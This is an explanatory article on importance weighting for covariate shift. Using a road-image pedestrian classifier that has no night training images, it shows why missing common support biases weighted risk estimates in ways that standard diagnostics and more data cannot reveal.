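# Importance weighting when deployment inputs fall outside the training data

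## Covariate shift, importance weights and common support

Importance weighting estimates an average over one population from a sample of another. In machine learning, developers mainly use it to correct for a change in the mix of inputs between training and deployment. Each training example is weighted by how common its kind of input is in deployment relative to training. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that reweighting remains a common approach a quarter of a century after its introduction. However much data there is, the method requires every kind of input that occurs in deployment to occur in training too. This requirement is easy to overlook because the calculation still returns a number even when the requirement is not met.

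### Risk and covariate shift

A fixed predictor f takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ scores that prediction against the true label y. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of f is its average loss over a stated distribution of inputs and labels, so with the zero-one loss it is the error rate.

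The distribution has to be stated because the same predictor has one risk on the training distribution and another in deployment. The training risk is easy to estimate by averaging the losses on labelled examples held out from fitting. The deployment risk matters to a user, but it is harder to estimate because the labels usually do not exist yet.

How well the training examples can substitute for the missing deployment labels depends on what has changed. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe several kinds of change. The proportions of the labels may change while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, the labels may become noisy, or everything may change at once, which is the hardest case. Under *covariate shift* (a covariate is an input variable), the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of the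 label given the input stays the same. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of two hospitals whose patients differ demographically but have the same relation between symptoms and disease.

### The importance-weighting identity

When inputs come in a handful of kinds, a distribution is a list of probabilities. When they vary continuously, a *density* does the same work: its integral over a region gives the probability that an input falls there. Write p(x) for the training density of an input and q(x) for its deployment density. The *importance weight* is the ratio

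w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

An input twice as common in deployment as in training has weight 2. Now multiply each loss by its weight and average over the training distribution:

∫∫ [q(x) / p(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y) · p(y | x) · p(x) dy dx = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) · p(y | x) · q(x) dy dx.

The p(x) in the denominator cancels the p(x) of the training distribution and leaves q(x). Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in deployment as in training, so the right-hand side equals the deployment risk. Kimura and Hino (2024) give the same derivation line by line in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* and connect it to importance sampling, a simulation technique for which they cite 1951 work by Kahn and Harris. Importance sampling estimates an average over a distribution that is hard to sample by sampling an easier one and correcting with the ratio of the two densities.

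An example with invented numbers for the hospitals illustrates the cancellation. Suppose a diagnostic model is trained at a hospital where 80% of patients are under sixty, then used at one where 50% are. On 1,000 held-out patients from the first hospital, it misdiagnoses 32 of the 800 younger ones (4%) and 40 of the 200 older ones (20%), an overall error of 7.2%. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. After weighting, the 32 mistakes count as 20 and the 40 count as 100, which gives 120 in 1,000, or 12%. Calculating the second hospital's error directly, as half of 4% plus half of 20%, also gives 12%.

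That calculation used no labels from the second hospital. The weight depends only on inputs, so unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to estimate it. One popular way is to train a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, then convert its odds into weights. Estimation adds its own errors, but the condition discussed here applies even when every weight is known exactly.

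*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied the identity to covariate shift. It used the weights to fit a model rather than to evaluate a finished one, in settings such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ in make-up from the population. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth, then in large samples the best weight for each observation is the density ratio, but if the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best line depends on which part of the curve the inputs cover, whereas a model that can reproduce the whole curve has the same best fit wherever the inputs fall.

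That result has contributed to a long argument about whether large neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit almost anything, benefit from weighting at all. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, review experiments in which the effect of the importance weights faded as training went on, and prove that a flexible model can still need them if it is misspecified. The argument is about training and does not extend to a fixed predictor, whose average loss depends on the mix of inputs regardless of how the predictor was produced.

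### The support condition

The cancellation divides by p(x), so it is defined only where p(x) is above zero. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive density or probability. For an input inside the deployment support but outside the training support, the weight would be a positive number divided by zero.

Gogolashvili and colleagues state formally that the deployment distribution of inputs must be *absolutely continuous* with respect to the training distribution, meaning that any set of inputs with probability zero in training must also have probability zero in deployment. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, write this as Q ≪ P, where Q is the deployment distribution and P is the training distribution. When both distributions have densities, the condition means that the training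 support contains the deployment support, except perhaps for a set that has probability zero in deployment. This condition is called *common support* for short, although the two supports need not be equal. Causal inference has a closely related condition called positivity.

Absolute continuity can fail even when every deployment input lies within the range of the training data. If the exposure times of training photographs are spread smoothly between 1 and 20 milliseconds, the probability that a photograph has an exposure of exactly 10 milliseconds is zero. If the deployed camera is locked at exactly 10, that probability becomes one, so absolute continuity fails. Most practitioners would use the training photographs with exposures near 10 milliseconds, and they would probably be right. But this requires an extra assumption that the identity does not include, namely that the loss changes little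 between neighbouring exposures.

Importance weighting requires the training distribution to cover the deployment inputs, but not the reverse. Suppose the training set includes snow scenes and the deployment city never has snow. Then q(x) is zero for those scenes while their training density is positive, so their weight is zero and they drop out. The money spent labelling them is wasted and the estimate uses fewer examples, but the identity is still exact. If deployment includes snow and training does not, weighting the other examples cannot account for the snow scenes, because weights only rescale measured losses and none were measured on snow.

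Art Owen gives a slightly more precise version of the rule in lecture slides on simulation (Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*). The sampling density must be positive wherever the product of the target density and the quantity being averaged is non-zero. Missing inputs therefore do no harm if the loss on them is zero. If a classifier made no errors on snow scenes, the weighted estimate of its loss would be correct even with no snow scenes in the sample, though nobody could know this without labelled snow scenes. Owen's "safe harbour" is to cover the whole target support, which works whatever the quantity is. The common variant that divides by the sum of the weights needs this full coverage even where the loss is zero. In simulation the analyst can choose a sampling distribution that meets these conditions, but in machine learning the training set has often already been collected by the time anyone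 checks them.

### Four ways the supports can relate

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four possible relationships between the training and test supports. They compare supports over input-label pairs because they also let the distribution of labels given inputs change. When that distribution is fixed, comparing the supports of the inputs is enough.

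| Relation | Inputs only in training | Inputs only in deployment | Does the identity hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal supports | none | none | yes |
| Training wider | some | none | yes |
| Deployment wider | none | some | no |
| Partial overlap | some | some | no |

Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted training average equals the deployment risk for every classifier when the supports are equal or the training support is wider. They also prove that the average is below the risk for every classifier when the deployment support is wider or the supports only partly overlap, provided the loss is always positive. (The zero-one loss can be zero, so Owen's loophole can apply to it.) Fang and colleagues treat two supports as different only if the difference has non-zero probability, so an input of probability zero does not change a problem's row.

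They also think the two unsafe relations are the more common ones today, which they attribute to biases in how people collect data. A typical case is a class with several subclasses, only some of which are in the training set.

A classifier may perform well even when the estimate is unsafe. In a toy experiment, Fang and colleagues spread points of two colours over a grid of four squares, with training data from the left two squares and test data from all four. A classifier trained with importance weights did well on the whole grid in one version and failed completely in another, although the training data covered the same half of the grid both times.

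### Rare inputs and absent inputs

Very large weights and undefined weights are different problems, but they are easy to confuse because both appear as trouble with scarce data. Liu and colleagues give an example of very large weights in which training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the deployment density is −log x. The training density is 1, so the weight is also −log x. It is about 7 at x = 0.001 and about 14 at x = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as x approaches 0. But the weight is finite at every positive x, the supports match, and the identity holds exactly.

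Large weights make the estimate less precise. Wang and Goel describe a deployment distribution that mostly matches a uniform training distribution but draws a small extra share of its inputs from one tiny corner of the space. If the extra share is 5% and the corner holds one training input in 10,000, their formula gives a weight there of about 501. A sample of a few thousand examples may contain one such input or none, so the estimate can vary widely from sample to sample. A large enough sample fixes this.

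Instead of waiting for a larger sample, practitioners usually cap the weights or raise them to a power between 0 and 1, accepting some bias to get a steadier estimate. Both steps change how much the existing examples count, but neither adds the kinds of examples missing from the training data. An anomaly detection method in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), for example, clips extreme weights to soften the effects of limited overlap, but also assumes that the training support sufficiently contains the deployment support.

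Night scenes can be well covered or rare in road-image datasets. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) observe in *ACDC* that daytime, clear-weather images dominate most prominent driving datasets. In BDD100K, a large collection, about 40% of the images for object detection were taken at night, but only 3% of the images labelled pixel by pixel were (345 images). If a system trained on the pixel-labelled images met night scenes 30% of the time, each night image would have a weight of 10. The estimate would be noisy, but the identity would still hold. If none of the training images were taken at night, the weight would be undefined.

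### The running example: a road-image classifier

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to decide whether a road image contains a pedestrian. Of the training images, 80% show daytime, 20% show dusk and none show night. In the customer's deployment, 40% of images show daytime, 30% show dusk and 30% show night. On held-out labelled images, the classifier is wrong 5% of the time by day and 10% at dusk, but nobody has measured its error at night.

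| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training images | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of deployment images | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Importance weight | 0.5 | 1.5 | undefined |
| Error rate | 5% | 10% | unknown |

Each day image gets a weight of 0.5 (0.4/0.8) and each dusk image a weight of 1.5 (0.3/0.2). The ratio for night is 0.3/0, which is undefined. Day and dusk are the covered part of deployment and night is the uncovered part, so the *uncovered share*, the probability that a deployment input falls outside the training support, is 30%. This is the "deployment wider" row of the earlier table. If the developer had also trained on snow scenes that the customer never encounters, the case would be partial overlap, and night would still be missing from the training data.

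The example deliberately leaves out other difficulties. The shares and the two measured error rates have no sampling noise. Within each lighting condition, the mix of scenes is the same in training and deployment, so a day error rate from one carries over to the other. The label given the image also stays fixed, because whether a frame contains a pedestrian does not depend on who took it or when the system was deployed. Every failure in the example therefore comes from the missing night images alone.

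## What the weighted estimate returns when some inputs are missing

The developer of the road-image classifier can still calculate the weighted error. Suppose the two measured error rates come from 1,000 held-out images, 800 by day and 200 at dusk, and the classifier gets 40 day images and 20 dusk images wrong. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the 40 day mistakes count as 20 and the 20 dusk mistakes count as 30, so the weighted error is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, compared with 6% without weights. The correction for deployment makes the classifier look slightly better, even though the customer's images are darker than the training images and 30% of them show a condition absent from training.

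### The covered and uncovered terms

Write r(x) for the average loss on inputs of kind x. The deployment risk averages r(x) over all deployment inputs, and it splits into two terms:

R(f) = ∫_covered r(x) · q(x) dx + ∫_uncovered r(x) · q(x) dx.

As the training sample grows, the weighted average settles at its expected value over the training distribution. Training inputs never fall in the uncovered part, so that expected value contains nothing from it:

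∫_covered [q(x) / p(x)] · r(x) · p(x) dx = ∫_covered r(x) · q(x) dx.

The weighted average therefore converges to the covered term alone. Subtracting the true risk gives the bias:

bias = −(uncovered share) × (average loss on uncovered inputs).

For the road images, the covered term is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.05. The uncovered term is 0.3e, where e is the unknown error rate at night, so the true risk is 0.05 + 0.3e. The true error is 11% if e is 20%, and 20% if e is 50%, but the estimate is 5% in both cases because its calculation does not include e. The bias formula does not depend on sample size, so more day and dusk images would not reduce the bias. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) and *DOLCE* (2025) derive the same formula for decision rules, where the data lack actions rather than inputs.

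The formulas above assume that both distributions have densities. The Lebesgue decomposition theorem extends the split to any pair of distributions. The deployment distribution can be written in exactly one way as the sum of two pieces. One piece is absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution, so it has a density ratio, and weighting the training distribution by that ratio reproduces it. The other piece is *singular*, meaning it lies entirely on a set of inputs that has probability zero in training. For the road images, the absolutely continuous piece gives 0.4 to day and 0.3 to dusk, and the singular piece gives 0.3 to night. Weighting can reproduce only the absolutely continuous piece, whose total is 0.7 rather than 1.

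Work on importance weighting usually assumes from the start that the deployment distribution has no singular piece, meaning no probability on a set of inputs that has zero probability in training. For example, Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, assume absolute continuity before they define the ratio that their neural network must learn.

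The theorem also applies to the camera locked at an exposure of exactly 10 milliseconds, where the whole deployment distribution is singular. No training photograph has exactly that exposure, and the density ratio is zero at every other exposure, so the weighted error is zero for any classifier, however bad.

When the inputs are sequences, gaps in coverage grow quickly with length. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) survey problems of this kind in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, such as predicting the results of a new control policy from records of an old one. A sequence's weight is the product of its steps' weights, so a single step into a region absent from the data leaves the whole sequence without a weight. If each step has an independent 1% chance of entering such a region, a sequence of 100 steps avoids it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the weighted average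 omits the other 63% of sequences. The 37% still have ordinary weights, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that one such gap makes the two distributions over sequences mutually singular, meaning that they do not overlap at all.

### Why the calculation looks healthy

The missing inputs never cause a division-by-zero error or an infinite weight, because the program divides q(x) by p(x) only at examples in the training sample, which cannot contain inputs where p(x) is zero. The developer sees only weights of 0.5 and 1.5.

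The usual diagnostics rely on the same weights. The best known is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 when one example has nearly all the weight. For the 1,000 road images it is 700²/650, or about 754, which most practitioners would consider comfortable. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that a low value is a sign of a problem but a high value does not guarantee a reliable estimate.

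Losing more of the deployment distribution can even raise the effective sample size. If the developer had trained on day images only, every weight would be 0.4 and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000, with 60% of deployment missing. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves the general version of this for neural samplers, which are networks trained to generate draws from a target distribution. Here the sampler's own distribution corresponds to training and the target to deployment. If the sampler reproduces one region of the target exactly and never draws from the rest, all its weights are equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum, however much of the target is missing.

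Xu also measured the effect on a target made of eight well-separated clusters in 16 dimensions. A sampler built to demonstrate the effect matched one cluster exactly and missed 87% of the target, yet its effective sample size was 98% to nearly 100% of its draws. Networks trained in the ordinary way gave similar results. Those that reached two of the eight clusters had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% and missed 78% to 87% of the target. The effective sample size measures how well the sample fits the part of the target it covers. It does fall when a sampler reaches every region but in the wrong proportions, because the weights then vary.

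Confidence intervals do not account for the missing inputs either. With 1,000 images, a standard 95% interval around the road-image estimate runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, it narrows to between 4.9% and 5.1%. If the night error is 20%, the true figure is 11%, which is outside both intervals, and the larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The sample variance can also mislead in a finite sample when the supports match. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes simulations of rare events in which a badly chosen sampling distribution yields many examples of the event, all with moderate weights. The sample variance then looks reassuring, but the estimate may be far too low.

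### The average weight

One simple quantity does react to the gap. Averaging the weights themselves over the training distribution gives

∫_covered [q(x) / p(x)] · p(x) dx = ∫_covered q(x) dx = 1 − (uncovered share).

With common support, the average weight is 1. For the road images it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7, and the shortfall of 0.3 equals the share of night images in deployment. In the 1,000-image sample, the weights add up to 700.

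Xu proves the same identity for neural samplers, where it is harder to use. A neural sampler's target density is typically known only up to a constant, so the average weight equals that constant times the covered share, and finding the covered share requires a separate estimate of the constant. The developer doesn't have this problem if the weights are exact, because both densities integrate to 1.

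However, a sample average below 1 can mean either that some deployment inputs are absent from the training data or that the sample happened to miss them. In Wang and Goel's example, where an extra 5% of deployment inputs come from one rare corner, a sample of 1,000 training inputs has about a 90% chance of containing nothing from that corner. Every weight in such a sample is 0.95, so the average is 0.95 and the effective sample size is the full 1,000. The numbers would be the same if the corner were absent from training, but a larger sample solves the problem only if the corner is present and rare.

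### Missing inputs count as zero loss

The developer would also get 5% by averaging over all three lighting conditions with a night error of zero: 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 0%. Plain weighting implicitly assigns a loss of zero to every uncovered input. Zero is about the least plausible night error for a classifier that has never seen a night image.

The problem is obvious when the classifier is scored by accuracy instead of error. It gets 760 day images and 180 dusk images right. Weighted, these count as 380 and 270, which gives an accuracy of 65%. This accuracy and the 5% error should add up to 100%, but they add up to 70% because both calculations score the night images as zero. Zero error would mean that the classifier is never wrong at night, while zero accuracy would mean that it always is.

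The choice of zero point therefore matters, which is not the case under common support. Adding a constant c to every loss ought to raise the estimated risk by c, but here it raises it by only 0.7c. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out a practical consequence for recommender systems. To reduce noise, practitioners often subtract a constant β, called a baseline, from every reward before weighting and add it back afterwards. With common support this does not change the expected result. Without it, the expected result becomes

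(plain weighted average) + β × (uncovered share),

which amounts to filling in β for everything uncovered. Applied to the road-image error with β = 0.5, the same step would turn 5% into 20%.

The gap in that paper comes from an ordinary design choice. A platform tuning its ranking parameters might try values drawn uniformly at random from within a fixed percentage of the current ones. Because almost no recorded value exactly matches a new setting, analysts smooth the setting with a bell curve to evaluate it. Its tails extend beyond the range the platform tried, so common support fails.

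### What the common variants return

Practitioners seldom use the plain average with exact weights. The usual modifications give different estimates for the same 1,000 images. Each estimate, except the one with capped weights, would be correct for some value of the night error.

| Calculation | Estimated error | Night error that would make it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted error | 5% | 0% |
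| One minus the weighted accuracy | 35% | 100% |
| Weighted error divided by the average weight | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Weights capped at 1 | 4% | none (it would have to be negative) |
| Weights from a classifier that cannot tell dusk from night | 8% | 10% |

**Dividing by the sum of the weights.** The *self-normalised* estimate divides the weighted mistakes by the sum of the weights, 700, instead of the number of images, 1,000, which gives 50/700, or 7.1%. This is the risk on the covered inputs only, with day and dusk images mixed in the customer's proportions of four to three. Using it as an estimate of the full deployment risk assumes that the average loss on night images equals the covered average. Its bias is the uncovered share times the difference between the average covered loss and the average uncovered loss, so it may be too high or too low.

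Self-normalising also removes the warning signs. The rescaled weights average 1 by construction, and the error and accuracy estimates, now 7.1% and 92.9%, add up to 100%. Adding a constant to every loss now moves the estimate by exactly that constant, as the formulas in *Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score* (2020) show. These properties are good when the supports match, but *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of ad placement on Bing, rejects dividing by the sum of the weights because it "would give erroneous results" when the data leave parts of the space poorly explored.

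Capping the weights, or clipping, makes the estimate worse here. With a cap of 1, the dusk images lose a third of their weight and the estimate falls from 5% to 4%. If the loss cannot be negative, capping never raises the estimate on any sample, and the uncapped estimate is already too low on average.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* uses a harsher form of clipping that sets weights above a threshold (in practice the fifth-largest weight in the data) to zero. This treats barely explored regions like unexplored ones and splits the target average into a part that the remaining weights can estimate and a part that they cannot. The average of the clipped weights estimates the fraction of the target distribution that the first part covers. For the road images, that fraction is 0.7 as long as the threshold is above 1.5.

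**Estimated weights.** In practice the developer rarely knows the two densities and has to estimate the weights, often from the odds given by a second classifier that distinguishes deployment images from training images. Suppose the 1,000 training images include 800 taken by day, 200 at dusk and none at night, while the 1,000 deployment images include 400, 300 and 300. A perfect classifier would give odds of 0.5 by day, 1.5 at dusk and infinity at night. A real classifier is seldom completely certain. If it gives a night image a 98% probability of coming from deployment, the odds are 49, which looks like the weight of an input that is rare in the training data rather than absent from it. Chen and colleagues point out that the data do not constrain a fitted ratio outside the region they cover.

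The errors tend to make the gap look smaller. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) reports that even for two simple bell curves, the estimated ratio can be far below the true one where the denominator is close to zero. Some methods then reduce large weights further. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* gets its weights from a classifier such as a random forest and applies them to both the calibration data and the test cases. It moves any weight outside the middle 90% of the observed weights to the nearest edge of that range. A huge weight on a test case from an uncovered region might have alerted someone, but this step would reduce it to an ordinary large weight.

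A classifier can also hide the gap completely. Suppose it uses coarse brightness readings that don't distinguish dusk from night. The combined dark group contains 200 training images and 600 deployment images, so each dusk image gets a weight of 3. The average weight is now 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, which no longer shows that anything is missing. The estimated error is 8%, because the dusk images now also represent the night images. Night images may well resemble dusk images more than day images, and 8% may be closer to the truth than 5%, but there are no labeled night images to support that estimate.

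Some estimators require the average weight to be 1. Enabe and Provasi make this a hard constraint on their network and describe an older method, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, that also normalises the ratio. The constraint is correct under absolute continuity, which they assume. If it were applied to the road images and the day and dusk weights stayed in the right proportion, they would rise from 0.5 and 1.5 to about 0.71 and 2.14, and the estimate would again be 7.1%. Enabe and Provasi also allow optional constraints that match the weighted training average of a chosen feature to its deployment average. For the feature "taken at night", the weighted training average is zero under any weights and the deployment average is 0.3, so no network could satisfy the constraint. That would expose the problem, but only if the developer had thought to add a constraint for night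 images.

Changing the denominator avoids infinite ratios. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* compares one of two densities with an equal mixture of the two. Here that would mean dividing the deployment density by the average of the training and deployment densities, which gives night images a weight of 2. But estimating the deployment risk with these weights requires labelled examples from the mixture, half of which are deployment images, including night images.

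### Training a classifier with the weighted loss

If developers train the classifier by minimising the weighted loss, the missing term also affects which classifier they get. Fang and colleagues use the split into covered and uncovered terms to prove that, if the loss is strictly positive and some deployment inputs are uncovered, the weighted average is too low for every classifier. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is strictly positive as long as the network's outputs are finite, because it reaches zero only when the network gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1.

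An objective that underestimates the risk can still lead to a good classifier. Fang and colleagues note that an objective equal to half the risk would have the same minimiser as the risk. They therefore distinguish a *risk-consistent* objective, which equals the risk for every classifier, from a *classifier-consistent* one, which only needs to have the same minimiser. Without common support, weighting is never risk-consistent, and their four-square experiment shows that it may or may not lead to the best classifier.

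Because the training inputs fill only the left half of the grid, their density there is twice the test density, and every training point has a weight of 1/2. Equal weights do not change which classifier is best, so importance weighting here is the same as ordinary training with the loss halved. In both versions of the experiment, the top-left square is red and the bottom-left square is blue, so a horizontal line can separate them.

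The two versions differ only on the right, where there are no training data. In the first, the right-hand squares repeat the pattern, with red above blue, so extending the horizontal line across the grid classifies all four squares correctly. In the second, the right-hand colours are reversed, making the grid a checkerboard. The same line then classifies only the left-hand squares correctly, for an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. Fang and colleagues proved this and also tested it in an experiment with 200 training points and one validation point per square. Weighted training did better than training on the four validation points alone in the first version and worse in the second.

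The two versions have the same training points, labels and exact weights, and the horizontal line has zero weighted error in both, so weighting cannot explain why one classifier succeeded and the other failed. The difference is whether the colours on the right happened to match the way the classifier extended its boundary. The proof assumes, as Fang and colleagues state in a footnote, that the classifier carries what it learned over to the new squares in the simplest way. The weighted objective has the same value for all classifiers that are equally good on the left, whatever they predict on the right, so without that assumption even the successful version has no guarantee. Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add labelled examples from the uncovered region to the training objective.

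### An estimator for the opposite mismatch

*Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) proposes an estimator for training data that include inputs absent from deployment. It does not address deployment inputs missing from the training data, although its name suggests that it might. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier for handwritten letters will read English, but its labelled letters come from German documents and include characters that English does not use.

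Ordinary weighting is correct on average in this case, but it adds unnecessary noise. Thomas and Brunskill illustrate the problem with a sample spread evenly between 0 and 2, a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a quantity that equals 1 everywhere in the target range, so the right answer is 1. Points inside the target range have a weight of 2, so the ordinary estimate is 12/10, or 1.2, if 6 of 10 sampled points fall there, and 0.8 if 4 do. The error comes entirely from how many points land in the range.

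Their estimator discards the points outside the target range, averages the weighted values of the rest, and multiplies by the known probability that a sampled point lands in the range. In the example that probability is 1/2, and the estimate is exactly 1 whenever at least one point lands there. In a variant with 50 sampled points and a target range covering a quarter of the sampled range, the mean squared error fell from about 6.08 with ordinary weighting to 0.086. The estimator also did much better than ordinary weighting in a simulation of insulin dosing for a diabetic patient when the new policy used only a narrow part of the dose range already tried.

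The new estimator does not restore missing inputs. All of the theorems assume that the sampling distribution covers every target input where the quantity being averaged is non-zero. The abstract mentions settings in which ordinary importance sampling is biased and the new estimator is not, but that bias arises only when one considers just the samples with at least one point in the target range. If the training set for the road-image classifier also contained snow scenes, the estimator would discard them and give a steadier estimate of the same 5%. With only day and dusk images, there is nothing to discard, and the formula reduces to ordinary importance weighting.

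## Why the missing risk cannot be learned from the existing data

The missing term in the road-image example is 0.3e, where e is the classifier's error rate at night. Plain weighting sets e to zero, and the other variants use other values. A short proof shows that no estimator can determine e from the day and dusk images.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the developer has a fixed classifier f, m labelled training images and n unlabelled images from the customer. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds with the same training and deployment distributions of images, and the same correct label for every day and dusk image. In world A, the correct label of every night image is whatever f predicts, so f makes no mistakes at night. In world B, the correct label of every night image is the opposite of what f predicts, so f is always wrong at night. Covariate shift holds in both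 worlds, because in each one the same labelling rule applies in training and deployment.

The labelled images all show day or dusk, where the two rules agree, so any set of them is equally probable in worlds A and B. The same is true of the unlabelled images, because the two worlds differ only in labels. The dataset therefore has the same probability distribution in both worlds, for every m and n. An estimator is a calculation on the dataset, perhaps using random numbers as well, so its output also has the same distribution in both.

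But the risks differ. The risk is 0.05 in world A and 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35 in world B. For any estimate R̂,

|R̂ − 0.05| + |R̂ − 0.35| ≥ 0.30,

because no number can be close to both. Averaging over datasets, the expected error in world A and the expected error in world B add up to at least 0.30, so one of them is at least 0.15. Someone who ignored the data and always reported 0.20 would be off by exactly 0.15 in both worlds, and no estimator has a better worst case than that. The plain weighted error of 5% is exactly right in world A and off by 0.30 in world B.

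For any two worlds that differ only on uncovered inputs, the worst-case error is at least

½ × (uncovered share) × (difference between the average uncovered losses).

The argument also applies to training a new classifier. Each night prediction is right in exactly one of worlds A and B, so any classifier's night error rates in A and B add up to 100%. No matter how the developer trains the classifier, its expected night error is at least 50% in one of the two worlds.

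Only one labelling rule is correct. A person could find out which by labelling each night image according to whether it contains a pedestrian, but those labels are not in the existing dataset.

### More data, better weights and larger models

The two-worlds bound does not depend on sample size, so it applies even with infinite data. A larger training sample eventually includes inputs that are rare in training, but never those outside the training support. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) show in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that infinite samples would reveal the training distribution of inputs, the deployment distribution of inputs, and the correct labels on the training support. Worlds A and B agree on all three, so no amount of this data can distinguish them.

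Better weights do not help either. The weights depend only on the two input distributions, which A and B share, and the example assumes that the developer knows them exactly.

A larger model still computes its answer from the same data. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, proves a general version of this limit while arguing that complex models alone cannot discover scientific mechanisms. Suppose two mechanisms produce the same distribution of data but imply different answers to some question. Then, at any sample size, every estimator has probability at least 1/2 of giving the wrong answer under at least one of the mechanisms. The answer is not *identified*, meaning that the distribution of the observable data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely. McCormick concludes in a corollary that scale cannot resolve this as long as the data keep coming from the same source.

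The ambiguity is easy to construct with flexible models. McCormick takes any function that fits the data and adds a smooth bump inside a region that contains no data. The new function fits the data exactly as well as the original but gives different answers in that region. McCormick notes that large neural networks can approximate such bumps.

A simulation in the same paper suggests that models can agree closely and still be wrong. McCormick trained 60 small neural networks to predict the visible traits of pea plants from those of their parents, using only crosses between two parents with round yellow peas. McCormick then had them predict the offspring of a round-yellow parent and a wrinkled-green one, in a cross where each of four offspring types has a probability of 1/4. The networks with the best test scores gave round yellow, on average, a probability of nearly 1/2. Measured by the sum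 of absolute differences across the four probabilities, their predictions were on average 0.095 from their shared mean, but that mean was about 0.5 from the correct answer. Retraining a model with different random seeds and checking that the results agree would not have caught the error. When McCormick added labelled data from other crosses, including the one the networks had to predict, the average predictions moved to between 0.24 and 0.26.

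"Scaling" often means adding new kinds of data as well as more of the same. The web photographs used to pretrain a large vision model probably include many streets at night, so the model might well make a better pedestrian detector in those conditions. McCormick accepts that scaling can help this way, but attributes the gain to the new variation in the data. The road-image developer would still have no labelled night images to measure the improvement.

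### What unlabelled deployment images add

The developer can use the customer's unlabelled images to find the gap in the training data and estimate its size. If 300 of 1,000 were taken at night and none of the training images were, roughly 30% of deployment inputs fall in the gap. The 0.3 in the two-worlds bound comes from these images.

Running the classifier on the night images also cannot tell the developer whether they are in world A or world B. The images and the classifier are the same in both worlds, so the predictions and confidence scores are too. If the classifier predicts a pedestrian in 60% of night frames and 10% of day frames, the developer might reasonably suspect a fault, but only because of a belief from outside the dataset about how often pedestrians are out at night.

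### Covariate shift alone is not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, use pairs of worlds like these to prove limits on *domain adaptation*, the problem of learning a classifier for deployment from labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. They consider three assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The two input distributions are similar, in that they give nearly the same probability to every region where two classifiers of the chosen type disagree.
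- Some single classifier of that type has a low error on both distributions.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) considers three assumptions: covariate shift, similar input distributions in training and deployment, and the existence of a classifier in the hypothesis class with low error on both. It proves that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions. Earlier work had shown that those two are enough together, even without covariate shift.

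One of the paper's examples uses twelve points on a line, starting at 0 and spaced 2/23 apart. The six even-numbered points are the training inputs, all with label 0, and the six odd-numbered points are the deployment inputs, all with label 1. No point is in both sets, so covariate shift holds. The classifiers are thresholds, which predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 from the cutoff upwards, so the regions that matter for similarity are intervals. Because the points alternate, any interval's share of the training points is within 1/6 of its share of the deployment points. (The paper gives the difference as 2/23, but a direct count gives 1/6.) This difference shrinks towards zero as the points are spaced more closely. Yet any threshold with no training errors misclassifies at least five of the six deployment points.

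Changing the six deployment labels to 0 gives the second world. The training examples and the unlabelled deployment inputs are the same as before, but always predicting 0 is now perfect. Someone who plotted the inputs would see no gap between training and deployment, and would probably guess that neighbouring points have the same label. That guess is right only in the second world, and the covariate shift assumption does not determine which world is real.

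Ben-David and colleagues add that the covariate shift assumption is hard to contradict in practice. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input hardly ever appears in both the training and deployment samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption.

### When reweighting helps and when it harms

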